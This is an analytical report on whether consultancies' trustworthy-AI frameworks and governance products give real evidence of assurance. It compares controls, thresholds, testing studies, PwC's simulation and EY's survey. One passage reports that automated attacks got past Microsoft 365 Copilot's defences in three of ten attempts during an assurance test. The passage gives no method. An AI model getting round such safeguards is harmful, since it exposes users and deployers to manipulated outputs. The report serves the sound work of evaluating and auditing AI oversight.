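# Vendor frameworks for trustworthy AI: what they contain and whether they are evidence of assurance

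## What these frameworks are and what assurance means

A trustworthy AI framework is a named set of principles, controls, technical safeguards, roles and training for governing an organisation's use of artificial intelligence. Consultancies and technology companies publish these frameworks and sell services built around them. Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, has had one since 2020. On a sales page for the framework, *Our joint capabilities. Your trustworthy AI*, Deloitte tells prospective clients that "controls, guardrails and training" can equip an organisation to adopt new technology "safely, securely and compliantly". It adds that clients' customers "will trust that your AI doesn't discriminate".

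These factual claims could be false. A company could adopt every control Deloitte recommends and still hurt people, or adopt none and avoid trouble for a year by luck. Testing the promise requires finding out whether the controls exist, whether they could work, whether they did work month after month, and whether fewer people were harmed as a result. These are four separate claims, and sellers and buyers often treat evidence for one as if it settled another.

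### Where the frameworks came from and who buys them

*The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (Tollon and Vallor, 2025), a history of the field from the University of Edinburgh, dates the label "Responsible AI" to 2017. AI companies and large consultancies used it for their research on making AI products meet public expectations of fairness, privacy and safety. PwC, Accenture, Microsoft, Google, IBM and Meta have since written internal documents under that label, each with its own list of principles.

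Academics were already publishing on "AI ethics" when the companies chose the word "responsible" instead. Tollon and Vallor suggest they did so because "ethics" implies open questions and a need for people who know about justice and rights, whereas an engineering team can be "responsible" by following the right process with the right tools, such as checklists and impact assessments. The companies never confirmed this interpretation of their motives, but it fits the products that followed. Tollon and Vallor also cite a 2021 count by De Laat, which found that only half of 24 large technology firms with AI guidelines had taken any concrete step to put them into practice.

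Deloitte announced its own framework on 26 August 2020, with six dimensions: fairness, transparency, accountability, security, reliability and privacy. Deloitte (2020) addressed it to boards and senior executives, and opened the announcement with a survey in which 95% of companies using AI had concerns about its ethical risks and 56% were slowing adoption because of emerging risks. The firm offered the framework as a way to overcome that hesitation, and the benefits it listed were mostly commercial: a stronger brand, new customers, better staff retention, higher revenue and lower legal costs.

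Generative AI began arriving in offices in late 2022. Tollon and Vallor think this weakened the commercial case for responsible AI, and they point out that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter/X have all disbanded or cut teams that worked on it. Meanwhile, sales of AI governance platforms have grown. Companies use this software to keep an inventory of their AI systems and enforce policy on them. Gartner (2026), the technology research firm, estimates spending on these platforms at $275 million in 2026, up 77% in a year, and forecasts $462 million for 2027.

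The growth is probably real, but estimates of the market's size vary widely between analyst firms. Six months earlier, Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) put 2026 spending at $492 million and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2030. Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* projects $15.8 billion for 2030. The gap is so large that the two firms are almost certainly counting different products. All of these figures cover software and exclude consulting fees, from which a firm like Deloitte earns much of its money.

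*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gives the best count of sellers. It found 524 firms supplying what it calls AI assurance goods and services. Only 84 of them specialise in the work. Another 225 develop AI themselves, 182 are diversified firms, and 33 adopted AI and built the capability in-house. The firms sell advice, training and procedures, as well as technical tools for assessing AI systems. The specialists' main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where managers are used to paying for such checks.

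Most of these customers, according to DSIT, want to limit damage to their reputation. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of UK regulators, interviewed providers for *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024). The providers gave the same reason, though they saw laws such as the EU AI Act becoming a stronger motive. A buyer whose main worry is reputation can be content with a programme that looks credible, and has less reason to pay for a study of whether it prevents harm.

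### Controls, guardrails and training

*An Introduction to Internal Control*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, defines internal control as the rules, processes and specific procedures that an organisation puts in place to run efficiently, report accurately and obey the law. A single control, then, is any procedure or mechanism for preventing, detecting or correcting a specified risk. For example, a company might require a member of staff to sign off every AI-drafted letter before it goes to a customer.

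A guardrail is a technical control that checks or alters what goes into or comes out of an AI system while it runs. Deloitte's *Overcoming Barriers to AI* (2025) describes a global publisher whose generative AI tutor risked exposing students to harmful or inappropriate content. Deloitte's solution included testing several guardrail products and building safety controls into the development process. A filter that blocks a violent reply before the student sees it would be a guardrail in this sense. People in the trade also use the word much more loosely. *Internal audit's role in guiding AI responsibly*, an article in Accounting Today, calls controls in general "the guardrails that keep AI systems safe".

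Staff training is instruction meant to change how employees use, check or build AI systems. Deloitte's *Trustworthy AI governance in practice* includes both general education about AI governance for the whole workforce and "role specific upskilling" for people whose jobs the technology affects. An example of the second would be a session in which paralegals practise looking up every case a chatbot cites.

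The three words in Deloitte's promise overlap, because guardrails and training are both kinds of control. Deloitte's list of controls includes human review, IT and security measures, staff training, and the legal disclaimers that a chatbot displays. Some of these should be far more effective than others. A filter can stop a wrong answer from reaching the customer, while a disclaimer only warns the customer that the answer may be wrong. So the number of controls in a programme is a poor guide to how much protection it provides.

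### What counts as assurance

ICPAU, Uganda's accountancy body, notes in its *Guidelines on Conducting Assurance Engagements* that in everyday speech assurance is any type of work that gives the recipient confidence. The UK government uses the word almost as broadly in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), where companies that build AI, companies that deploy it and outside firms can all carry out assurance. The providers who spoke to DRCF complained that nobody agrees on which services count as assurance, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) finds that assurance is fragmented and largely ad hoc.

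Accountants define assurance much more strictly. The *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* lists five elements of an assurance engagement: a relationship between three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a report. A companion standard, ISAE 3000, contains the detailed rules for assurance on anything other than past financial accounts. Accountants in Malaysia use the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' version, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022).

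Suppose an insurer uses a language model to draft letters refusing claims. The three parties would be the insurer, which is responsible for the system; the practitioner, who examines it; and the intended users of the practitioner's report, perhaps a regulator or a business partner. The subject matter might be the insurer's checks on those letters between January and June. The criteria are the benchmarks for judging the checks, and they must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the intended users. The practitioner then gathers enough evidence of good enough quality and gives a written conclusion.

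AI frameworks fall short of this in their criteria. Deloitte's 2020 announcement left it to companies to "determine what constitutes fairness". The firm's current sales page presents each dimension as a list of questions. One is whether a model's performance metrics meet "desired thresholds", but the page doesn't specify any. This is sensible as advice, since a hospital and a mortgage lender need different thresholds, but an auditor cannot reach a conclusion without a specific criterion. Before anyone can give assurance that a lending model is fair, somebody has to define fairness with a criterion such as "approval rates for equally qualified men and women differ by no more than two percentage points", and defend that choice.

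Assurance has two levels, reasonable and limited. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states a positive opinion, for example that the controls met the criteria. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material misstatement.

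Consulting is outside the definition. If Deloitte designs a guardrail for a client, that is consulting, however good the guardrail is. When one contract includes both consulting and assurance, the standard applies only to the assurance part. A practitioner must decline the assurance work if they have reason to think that the independence rules will not be met. The obvious danger is a self-review threat, the accountants' term for the loss of independence when a firm assesses work that it designed or installed.

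Buyers can easily run into that danger. Deloitte lists guardrail design, control design and "AI assurance" on the same sales page. The International Accounting Bulletin reported that in August 2026 Deloitte expanded a service that combines advice and assurance and follows the Trustworthy AI framework. DRCF found that many providers who identify gaps in a client's system also offer to fix them. None of this proves that any firm has assessed its own work, and Deloitte's 2020 announcement includes a notice that accounting rules may bar some services for clients whose statements it attests. Still, a buyer offered "assurance" needs to ask what kind it is and who built the system being assessed.

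Buyers also cannot assume that AI assurance services are of good quality. The UK government describes their quality as "currently unclear" and cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could lead to harm.

### Four levels of evidence

Some sellers accept that they must prove their claims to be trustworthy. *From Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligence* (Depa, Vanvaria and colleagues, 2026), an article for Deloitte's rival EY, includes the words "trust must now be proven" in its subtitle. There are four levels of proof: existence, design, operation and outcome. Auditors routinely work with the first three, and evaluators of public programmes work with the fourth. The insurer's letters can illustrate all four. Suppose the insurer has one control, a rule that a claims handler must approve each refusal before it goes out.

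At the level of existence, an assessor checks whether the control is there. Someone opens the software and sees that a letter cannot be sent without an approval, and that the rule is in force in every office. Asking the manager gives only weak evidence. Similarly, under ISAE 3000, a practitioner seeking reasonable assurance must do more than question the responsible staff when checking whether controls over the reported information are in place.

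Design is about whether the rule could work if everybody followed it. If the handler sees the draft letter but not the claim file, they can correct the spelling but cannot spot a wrongful refusal. Giving the handler the file doesn't help if the insurer expects sixty approvals an hour, because that leaves too little time to read it. An experienced reader can find faults like these from documents alone, before the system has handled any claims.

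Assessing whether a control operates effectively requires records covering a period of time. According to GAO's *Deficiencies in Design, Implementation, or Operating Effectiveness*, the assessor looks at whether staff applied the control at the relevant times during the period, how consistently they did so, and who did it or by what means. For the insurer, that means six months of approval logs, including the weeks when half the team was on holiday and temporary staff were giving approvals. GAO gives the example of a failure at an agency that has a cost-estimating policy but lacks the trained staff to carry out the risk analysis. GAO adds that a control cannot operate effectively unless its design and implementation were sound. Sound design and implementation are not enough, however, because many well-designed controls go unused.

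The outcome level, which is the one customers care about, is whether the sign-off caused fewer of them to receive a wrongful refusal. GAO's *Program Evaluation* (2021), a glossary for federal agencies, defines an impact evaluation as one that estimates what would have happened without the programme. Suppose the insurer sent 300 wrongful refusals in the year before it introduced the rule and 200 in the year after. If the insurer also moved to a better language model that spring, the rule might have had no effect, because the number might have dropped to 200 anyway.

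The insurer needs a comparison to separate the two. It could introduce the sign-off in some offices first, chosen at random, and count errors in both groups. If sending unreviewed letters seems unacceptable, it could keep both the model's draft and the version the handler approved, and have specialists judge a sample of each without knowing which is which. That would measure how many errors the review removes, but not how much the remaining errors harm customers.

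There can be good evidence that a control operates even when it improves nothing. For example, every letter may have a logged approval from the right person at the right time, even though the handlers approve nearly everything because they have come to trust the model.

A framework document is evidence for the first two levels at most, and often for less. Vendors write it before any client has used the controls, and usually with no particular client in mind. KPMG's *Deploying trustworthy AI* (2026) is subtitled "An Illustrative Risk and Controls Guide", and Deloitte writes that there is "no one-size-fits-all framework" for effective AI processes. A reader can judge from such a general document whether a control makes sense in principle. Once a client has adapted it, with a named reviewer and a written rule, the client's version is a much better basis for judging the design and some evidence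 that the control exists, at least on paper. Neither version can contain logs from after it was written, or a comparison with what would have happened without the control. When Deloitte uses the word "safely", it is making a claim about how the controls work in use and what difference they make, so the evidence for it has to come from outside the framework.

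## What the main frameworks contain

A framework document can at best support claims about design, so its usefulness to an assessor depends on how much of a design it contains. An assessor can examine a control that has an owner, a test, a pass mark and a frequency, even before anyone has used it, but the principle that AI should be reliable gives them nothing to examine. Most of what the large vendors publish falls between the two, closer to the principle.

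Five of the best-known frameworks come from firms that sell advice: Deloitte, KPMG, PwC, EY and Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Microsoft and IBM, which mainly sell technology, describe in their documents how they govern their own AI and point customers to products for doing the same.

### Seven frameworks

Deloitte presents its framework as seven groups of questions, one more than the six dimensions it announced in 2020. The new group covers social responsibility, including the effect of AI on employees and on net-zero commitments. Many of the questions would be useful to discuss in a meeting, such as where the company physically stores its data, whether it can retrace how the system reached a decision, and whether anyone has run a penetration test, in which friendly testers attack the system as an adversary would. A client that answered every question honestly would know a great deal about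 its AI, but not whether its answers were good enough, because the framework does not include model answers.

KPMG's framework has ten pillars: accountability, data integrity, explainability, fairness, privacy, reliability, safety, security, sustainability and transparency. The firm has been writing controls for longer than most, and a leaflet from KPMG (2019) advertised a framework with 106 typical controls for 78 potential risks. In the 2025 US edition of its risk and controls guide, KPMG breaks the pillars down into risks, suggests controls for those risks, and turns five of the suggestions into worked examples with details such as deadlines. The 2026 UK edition covers the pillars and their risk categories in seven pages. In both editions, KPMG offers to write a customised guide for the client.

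Neither Deloitte nor KPMG seems to have taken much care in stating its principles. On Deloitte's page, the security questions appear under a sentence about "equitable application, access, and outcomes", which is repeated word for word from the fairness principle. KPMG's UK edition defines safety with the same sentence as security, so it omits the US edition's reference to "harm to people, businesses, and property". These are presumably editing slips, but a client that copied the text into its own policy would copy them too.

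*Quantifying the value of Responsible AI* (Golbin-Blumenfeld, Bernard and De Lallo, 2025) describes PwC's programme in three parts. The foundations are principles and policies, an inventory of the company's uses of AI, and a process for sorting those uses by risk. The operating model consists of roles, a governance committee, escalation procedures, company-wide training, and a matrix that matches risks to controls. The third part covers the life cycle of each application, with development standards, protocols for testing and monitoring, and a way of tracking fixes. An assessor would learn most from the matrix, but the article mentions it without giving its contents. Most of the article is about a simulation in which such programmes pay for themselves.

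EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* lists ten measures in three stages. A company first communicates its principles, then carries them out through controls, performance indicators and training, and finally oversees them through committees and independent audits. EY uses the measures mainly as survey questions. EY (2025) asked 975 senior executives which ones their companies had. The average was seven, but this count is evidence only that the measures exist.

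BCG lists six elements: an inventory with risk assessment, governance, reviews scaled to risk, controls in software development, testing and evaluation, and monitoring with response planning. It is also the most critical of its own market. BCG writes that many companies "are chasing the label, not the substance", meaning that they roll out policies and training but neglect testing. It recommends combining automated tests with human reviewers and names two of its own tools for this. It doesn't publish a score that a system should reach.

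Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) has the most detail about daily operation. The company's internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, has one chapter of requirements for teams that develop AI and another for teams that deploy it. Between July 2025 and June 2026, staff reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, along with more than 450 cases that the company classes as "Sensitive Uses". Microsoft has written response playbooks for 13 types of incident. It also reports that 99% of employees have completed its business conduct training, which covers responsible AI among other topics. These figures are some evidence that the controls exist and that people use them, but the number of reviews does not show how many harmful products the reviewers caught.

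IBM has three principles, four pillars and three "impact dimensions". Below these, it has an internal governance programme and a set of tools, some of them free. Granite Guardian, for example, is a family of models that screen a language model's inputs and outputs. IBM also sells software that keeps an inventory of a company's AI and routes each new model or data set through an approval process.

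The table compares the seven frameworks. "None named" means the public description doesn't mention one, though the firm may well supply it to a paying client.

| Framework | Principles | Listed controls | Guardrails | Training | Numerical thresholds | Required testing | Incident reporting | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Seven groups of questions | Manual review, IT and security controls, disclaimers | Built for each client | Staff and end users | "Desired thresholds", no figures | Questions about penetration tests and monitoring | Issue logging, as a service | Independent model testing, sold by Deloitte |
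| KPMG | Ten pillars | Suggestions by risk, five worked examples | Attack detection, "feedback loops" on outputs | Yearly course for AI developers | 85% in a staff test, five business days for fixes | Quarterly sample, tests after changes | Moderators answer reports of errors | Control testing, sold by KPMG |
| PwC, from Golbin-Blumenfeld and colleagues | Set by the client | Risk and control matrix | Mentioned, no detail | Company-wide | None named | Testing protocols, no detail | Escalation procedures | None named |
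| EY | Set by the client | Controls, real-time monitoring | None named | Workforce training | Performance indicators, no figures | None named | Escalation when AI agents misbehave | Independent assessments |
| BCG | Set by the client | Six elements | Controls in the code of AI agents | Ongoing, for users | None named | Automated tests with human review | Reporting channels, response plans | None named |
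| Microsoft | Six | Internal standard | Filters for malicious prompts and harmful content | Courses by role | Severity levels for flaws | Risk assessment, pre-release review | 13 playbooks | University testers, government institutes |
| IBM | Three principles, four pillars | Approval workflows | Granite Guardian | Online courses | None named | Built-in assessments, test toolkits | None named | None named |

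The column for numerical thresholds has the fewest entries. KPMG's 85% is the score that developers must get on a test after a course on fairness and accessibility. It measures the developers' knowledge, so a company could meet it with a model that discriminates.

### How much the word "control" covers

KPMG's controls are even more varied than Deloitte's. They include differential privacy, which adds random noise to training data so that nobody can recover an individual's details, watermarks on AI-generated images, and a campaign to inform people of their data rights. Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn regardless of what staff do, while the campaign works only if people notice it, understand it and then make a request that the company honours.

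Even a precisely worded control can be poorly designed. KPMG suggests telling users when a system collects their data for personalisation and letting them opt out. In the worked example for that control, a window appears with the sentence "I consent to the collection of my data through the use of this system", and the software blocks anyone who doesn't click "I acknowledge". A user who objects to the data collection therefore can't use the tool at all. An auditor could confirm that the window appeared every time, even though the company never offered the opt-out.

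### A chatbot that gets the refund policy wrong

A single error shows how specific the frameworks are. Suppose a clothing retailer accepts returns of sale items within 14 days, but its website chatbot tells a customer that she has 60. She buys a coat because of that answer and tries to return it on day 30, but the retailer refuses.

KPMG deals with this most directly under its safety pillar, in an entry on unreliable content such as hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact). The control is feedback loops that "continuously validate and verify system outputs". That gives a frequency but no owner or pass mark. The test is also incomplete, because KPMG doesn't specify what to compare the outputs with. Comparing each answer with the current returns policy would probably catch the 60-day error, but using a second language model to judge whether the answer sounded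 plausible might not, since many shops do give 60 days.

Another KPMG control puts a disclaimer at the start of every output, warning that the text may be inaccurate and that nobody should rely on it "without applying professional judgement". The control is easy to test, and its required frequency is clear. However, KPMG presumably wrote the disclaimer for employees. A shopper has no professional judgement to apply to a shop's refund rules, so a retail website could show the disclaimer on every answer without helping customers.

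The most useful control for the retailer is one of the worked examples: "Quarterly, the AI system owner reviews a sample of the AI system's outputs". The owner compares the sample with the company's performance and risk indicators. Staff must investigate and resolve any discrepancy above "established thresholds" within five business days, and must withdraw the system immediately if the discrepancy is major. The control specifies an owner, a test, a frequency and a deadline, but the retailer has to set the thresholds.

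The client also has to choose the sample size, which matters just as much. If 2% of the chatbot's refund answers are wrong and the owner reads 50 at random, there is a 36% chance that the owner will see no wrong answers. With 150 answers, the chance falls to 5%. If reviews are quarterly, an error that starts the day after one review can continue for nearly three months.

KPMG also says developers should test for errors whenever they change the AI system. This would catch a faulty new version, but could easily miss an error with a different cause, such as a manager shortening the return period without telling the people who run the chatbot. KPMG also says human moderators should respond to reports of inaccurate outputs and reverse decisions "in a timely manner", which might get this customer her money back if she complains.

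Deloitte would have the retailer ask whether customers know they are talking to an AI, whether legal disclaimers are in place, whether the model's performance meets the desired thresholds, who is accountable for what the AI decides or advises, and how the company will deal with a new version that gives different results. These are sensible questions, and the one about accountability should at least lead the retailer to name an owner. But none of them requires anyone to check the chatbot's answers against the returns policy, so the retailer could answer them all respectably while its chatbot was still promising 60 days. Deloitte sets no pass mark, and it says only that someone should monitor the model "continuously", not how often to check it.

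Microsoft has released ASSERT, an open-source framework that provides software rather than a written control. It turns written policies for AI agents into repeatable tests. A retailer building a chatbot with Microsoft's tools could write a rule that the chatbot must never promise a refund on a sale item after 14 days, and run the resulting tests after every change. For this error, that is a better test than anything in KPMG's or Deloitte's text. The retailer still has to decide who runs the tests, how often, and how many failures are too many.

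A complete control would fit in a short paragraph. For example, a company's head of customer service could be responsible for testing its chatbot's answers about refunds. Every Monday, and before any change to the chatbot or the returns policy, a script would ask the chatbot 300 refund questions with known answers. If more than three replies contradicted the policy, the chatbot would stop answering refund questions and pass those customers to a person.

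### The sellers' case

Sellers leave out figures like those mainly because they would be wrong for many other companies. Golbin-Blumenfeld and colleagues warn that using the same approach everywhere slows down harmless projects if the approach is heavy, and leaves the company open to serious harm if it is light. KPMG says that not every organisation needs every control, and advises readers to fit the relevant ones into the controls they already have.

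This explains the missing figures better than it explains the missing owners and tests. KPMG's quarterly review shows that a general document can include an example frequency and deadline that clients can change. These firms also have a commercial reason to keep the public version vague, because they sell the tailored version.

The sellers also argue that a framework gives people a common vocabulary. BCG points out that legal and compliance staff tend to think about regulations, while technical teams think about models and algorithms. A shared list of risks lets both groups use the same name for the same problem. Golbin-Blumenfeld and colleagues describe a financial services company that ran its AI projects through both its ordinary product process and a separate AI process, which caused confusion and delay. The company merged the two and gave developers templates and examples, and development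 then went faster. This is a consultancy's account of an unnamed company, without figures, but the problem is familiar.

The argument about responsibility is probably the strongest. Deloitte's *Trustworthy AI in practice* recommends defining who has a stake in a system's results and each person's role, from executives to workers on the plant floor. A refund chatbot involves at least the IT, customer service and legal departments, and each could easily assume that another was checking the answers. Naming one responsible person takes almost no effort. A framework that did only this could be worth having, although a company could also assign responsibility without a consultant.

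IBM's case for governance is mostly about speed. IBM's *Accelerating innovation through centralized AI governance* reports that the company has approved more than 2,000 data sets and models for potential reuse, so that teams don't have to start again with each project. The two chairs of IBM's Responsible Technology Board compare governance to the brakes on a car, which "give us the ability to drive faster". The comparison is apt, but it doesn't show that harm will fall, because a driver who uses better brakes to go faster may crash as often as before.

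### What comes from NIST and ISO

Much of the structure of these frameworks comes from two public documents. The first is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It has four functions: Govern (setting policies and responsibilities), Map (identifying the risks of a particular system), Measure (assessing and testing for those risks) and Manage (acting on the results). The second is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and regular reviews through which an organisation runs its AI. An outside body can certify an organisation against this standard.

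KPMG built its guide around both documents and the EU AI Act, and follows them closely in places. It tells companies to document "test sets, metrics, and the tools used" in testing, which is nearly the wording of an item in NIST's list. Microsoft organises its programme by NIST's four functions. The web version of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* explains that the company adds a central check before release to verify that teams have dealt with the risks.

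The lists of principles resemble NIST's list of what makes AI trustworthy, which includes reliability, safety, security, privacy and fairness. But Deloitte announced its dimensions in 2020, well before NIST released its framework, so Deloitte and NIST more likely drew on the same earlier discussion of AI ethics.

Vendors mostly add worked examples, software, training courses, and people to set it all up. A company with capable staff could write its own controls from NIST's four functions, which are free. Other companies pay a vendor to do the adaptation, and its quality depends on the consultants who do it, so a buyer can't judge it from the framework. The largest gap in NIST's document is that it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate, and vendors mostly leave that decision to the client too.

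### Two studies of frameworks as documents

Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), researchers at Swinburne University of Technology in Melbourne, screened 19,069 publications for *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* and found thirteen frameworks for auditing or assuring AI. They rated each framework from 0 to 5 on three scales, using 22 yes-or-no questions. The governance scale measures whether a framework breaks a broad claim down into risks, controls and explicit thresholds. The operations scale covers the evidence that the controls produce and whether it is machine-readable. The audit scale measures whether the framework has a definite method for reaching a verdict.

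One particularly sensible scoring rule gives a framework no credit for telling an organisation to keep a risk register unless it also supplies the register's structure or a template.

Level 1 means static documents, such as PDFs and signed statements, and level 4 means continuous, automated assurance. None of the thirteen reached level 4 on all three scales. NIST's framework scored 2 for governance, 1 for operations and 0 for audit, because it has no method for turning measurements into an audit conclusion. Two European procedures, CapAI and GAFAI, each scored 3, 2 and 2 on the same scales. One technical proposal, which records evidence on a blockchain, scored 4 for operations and 0 for governance and audit. It collects evidence continuously but has no standard for deciding whether the evidence is good or bad.

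Lupo and colleagues then scored their own framework and gave it a 4 on every scale, which is their target level and one below the maximum. They acknowledge that a scale of their own design could favour their framework, and they try to limit this with strict rules about evidence. In their worked example, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, passed overall despite failing one part of the assessment. Automated attacks got past its defences in three out of ten attempts, and the part that included those attacks scored 0.77 against a pass mark of 0.80. Good scores for data protection raised the total to 81.8%, just above the overall pass mark of 80%, and the verdict was "Green with Exceptions". The failure stays on record and triggers a repair, but a busy director might overlook it because the overall verdict is green.

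The study reveals little about the frameworks that companies buy, because its thirteen are mostly academic or public and include none of the seven in the table above. *Algorithm Assurance* (Boer, Beer and Praat, 2023) sets out an approach from inside KPMG and scores 1 on each scale in the table of scores, but the study's list of the thirteen has a different work in that place. Under the rule about templates, Deloitte's questions would presumably score low and KPMG's worked examples somewhat higher. The scores also measure readiness for automation rather than how well a framework prevents harm. A careful auditor with a paper checklist might protect more people than machine-readable data about useless controls.

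The second study, *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026), used the language model GPT-5.5 instead of human participants to examine how people in different jobs try to use NIST's framework. GPT-5.5 played four roles at a consumer lender: a top executive, a line executive, a middle manager and the owner of the AI system. Each role had to apply the framework to three problems: a poorly justified loan refusal, an apparent disparity affecting a protected group, and staff who had come to rely too heavily on the AI. The AI was either a conventional model that scores credit risk or a language-model assistant for the staff who assess loans. Five runs of each combination produced 120 responses, which a language model then scored against fixed criteria.

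All 120 responses got full marks for understanding the role and for turning the framework into suitable activities. Only 57 got full marks for governance value, which required that the activity reach someone with the authority to act and that a decision come back. Only 22 included a plausible mechanism for reducing risk, 17 for the credit-scoring model and 5 for the language-model assistant. The researchers suggest that the assistant is harder to govern because the risk comes from how staff use it as well as from the model itself. None of the 20 responses about over-reliance on the assistant reached the standard for risk reduction.

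These results do not show how often the framework reduces risk in real companies. Simons and Broniatowski state that they did not set out to predict how real people would behave, and a "yes" for risk reduction means only that the scorer found the mechanism convincing. The study also had no comparison group. Every response used NIST's framework, so the same model might have performed the same with Deloitte's questions or with no framework.

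The differences between roles are at least a good reason to look again at KPMG's quarterly review. The top executive got full marks for governance value in all 30 responses, and the system owner in only 3. The researchers attribute this to authority, since the owner may see a problem first but lack the power to stop the system. KPMG makes the AI system owner responsible for reviewing outputs and says that after a major discrepancy "the system is pulled back from production immediately", but it doesn't name who can order this. A retailer adopting the control would need to add that name, because an owner who finds the 60-day answer may otherwise have to ask permission to switch the chatbot off.

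## The sellers' own figures: simulations and surveys

The sellers' boldest claim about what responsible AI programmes achieve comes from PwC's computer simulation of hypothetical organisations. Golbin-Blumenfeld and colleagues reported in August 2025 that the simulated organisations with a robust programme "reduced the frequency of adverse AI-related incidents by as much as half". The same result in real companies would be evidence of outcomes, which a framework document cannot provide.

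PwC is open about using a simulation and explains why. Little data exists on how often AI incidents happen or what they cost. When PwC surveyed US executives in 2024, the top reason they gave for forgoing responsible AI measures was that they couldn't quantify the effects. A simulation supplies the missing numbers and gives PwC an answer to a common objection from potential clients.

### A simulation of hypothetical companies

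PwC simulated two sets of companies over five years. One set spends only enough to comply with the rules of its industry, while the other spends an extra 10% of its AI budget on a fuller responsible AI programme. The simulation used a system dynamics model, a set of equations in which quantities such as trust, spending and company value affect one another over time. PwC ran tens of thousands of scenarios, which differed in 22 variables such as AI adoption, budget size and regulation.

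Another of the 22 variables is "RAI effectiveness", where RAI stands for responsible AI. A buyer would want a study to measure this, but in PwC's model it is an input. PwC had data for some variables and used its experts' assumptions for others. The article doesn't give the effectiveness values or their source, but they were presumably assumptions, because there is so little data on incidents. If a modeller assumes that programmes prevent incidents, the simulated companies with programmes will have fewer incidents. The simulation then estimates how that would affect revenue, without testing whether the assumption is true.

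"As much as half" is also the best case. PwC puts the reduction at a third for US financial services, where the law already requires more. The article doesn't give the average or the worst case, which would be more useful to a buyer.

PwC adds that raising spending by three percentage points makes an incident about 18% less likely. If every further three points removed another 18% of the remaining risk, ten points would remove 48%, which is close to the best case. An equation would produce this kind of smooth relationship, though the match doesn't prove that the model contains such a rule. In real programmes the benefits are probably less even, and a company might get most of them from one good filter and none from the committees it sets up afterwards.

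The financial results depend even more on assumptions. PwC reports that companies with programmes reach valuations up to 4% higher. In PwC's worst case, an incident temporarily halves a company's value. Cutting the yearly chance of such an incident from 2% to 1% would save an average of 0.5% of the company's value per year, and the lasting benefit would be smaller because most of the value returns within months. So most of the 4% seems to come from what PwC calls a "trust halo", an increase in value that appears in the simulation even without an incident. PwC supports this with studies in which trusted companies perform better, but companies may also be trusted because they perform well.

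### Where the 2% comes from

In the simulation's baseline, 2% of companies have an adverse AI incident each year. To get this figure, PwC starts from an estimate that about 1 million midsized and large organisations use AI. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, received 233 incidents in 2024, which gives a rate of about 0.02%. PwC then assumes that only one in ten publicised incidents reaches the database, which raises the rate to 0.2%. Finally, it assumes that unpublicised incidents are ten times as common as publicised ones, and arrives at 2%.

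So the baseline includes about 99 incidents that PwC assumed for every one in the database. PwC is surely right that many incidents go unreported, but it gives no source for either factor of ten. The rate would be about 0.2% if both factors were three, and 21% if both were thirty.

The division by 1 million is doubtful too, because it treats every incident as the fault of a different company in that group. The database covers any event in which an AI system is implicated in harm to people, property or the environment. A fraudster who clones someone's voice could cause such an event even if no company had deployed the system.

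The lower the baseline, the less a buyer gets for the money, even if the programme halves the incident rate as claimed. At a baseline of 2%, in PwC's best case, 100 companies would have to run the programme for a year to prevent one incident, compared with 10,000 companies at the recorded rate of 0.02%.

### What a real test would need

Suppose researchers took a large group of companies, gave half of them the programme at random, and counted how many in each half had an incident within a year. They would want a good chance of detecting a real effect, and a low risk of mistaking luck for an effect. By convention, researchers often aim for an 80% chance of detection (the study's power) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm (its significance level). The number of companies needed in each half, n, is then approximately:

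n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of companies without the programme that have an incident, and p₂ is the same share for companies with the programme. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

For a fall from 2% to 1%, the part in square brackets is 0.0196 + 0.0099 = 0.0295, and the squared difference is 0.0001. So n is 7.84 × 295, or about 2,300 companies per group. Researchers would expect about 46 incidents in one group and 23 in the other. For the same halving at the recorded rate, from 0.02% to 0.01%, they would need about 235,000 companies per group. The two groups together would include almost half the companies in PwC's estimate.

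Other designs would need fewer companies. If researchers followed the companies for five years instead of one, they would need about 470 per group at PwC's rates. They could also count something more common than a publicised disaster, such as serious errors that reach a customer. If 20% of companies had such an error in a year and the programme halved that rate, about 200 companies per group would be enough, and a global consultancy may well have that many clients. The researchers would have to look equally hard for errors in both groups, because a company with a new monitoring system will find problems that it used to miss.

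### What 975 executives told EY

EY's figures come from a 2025 survey of executives at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. According to EY's *companies advancing responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes* (2025), 99% reported financial losses from AI-related risks and 64% reported losses of more than $1 million. EY estimates the average loss at $4.4 million, which is less than 0.5% of annual revenue for even the smallest of these companies.

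The figures that favour governance are about business results. Companies with real-time monitoring of their AI were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth and 65% more likely to report improved cost savings. These differences are relative, so if, for example, 44% of companies without monitoring reported improved revenue growth, 59% of companies with it would have done so. Neither figure measures harm to customers or anyone else outside the company.

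The respondents may not have known their own controls very well. On average they claimed seven of EY's ten measures, but only 12% could match suitable controls to all five AI risks EY asked about. About a quarter of chief information and technology officers got all five right, compared with 11% of chief risk officers and 6% of chief executives. If a chief executive can't tell which control suits which risk, their claim that the company has the right controls is weak evidence.

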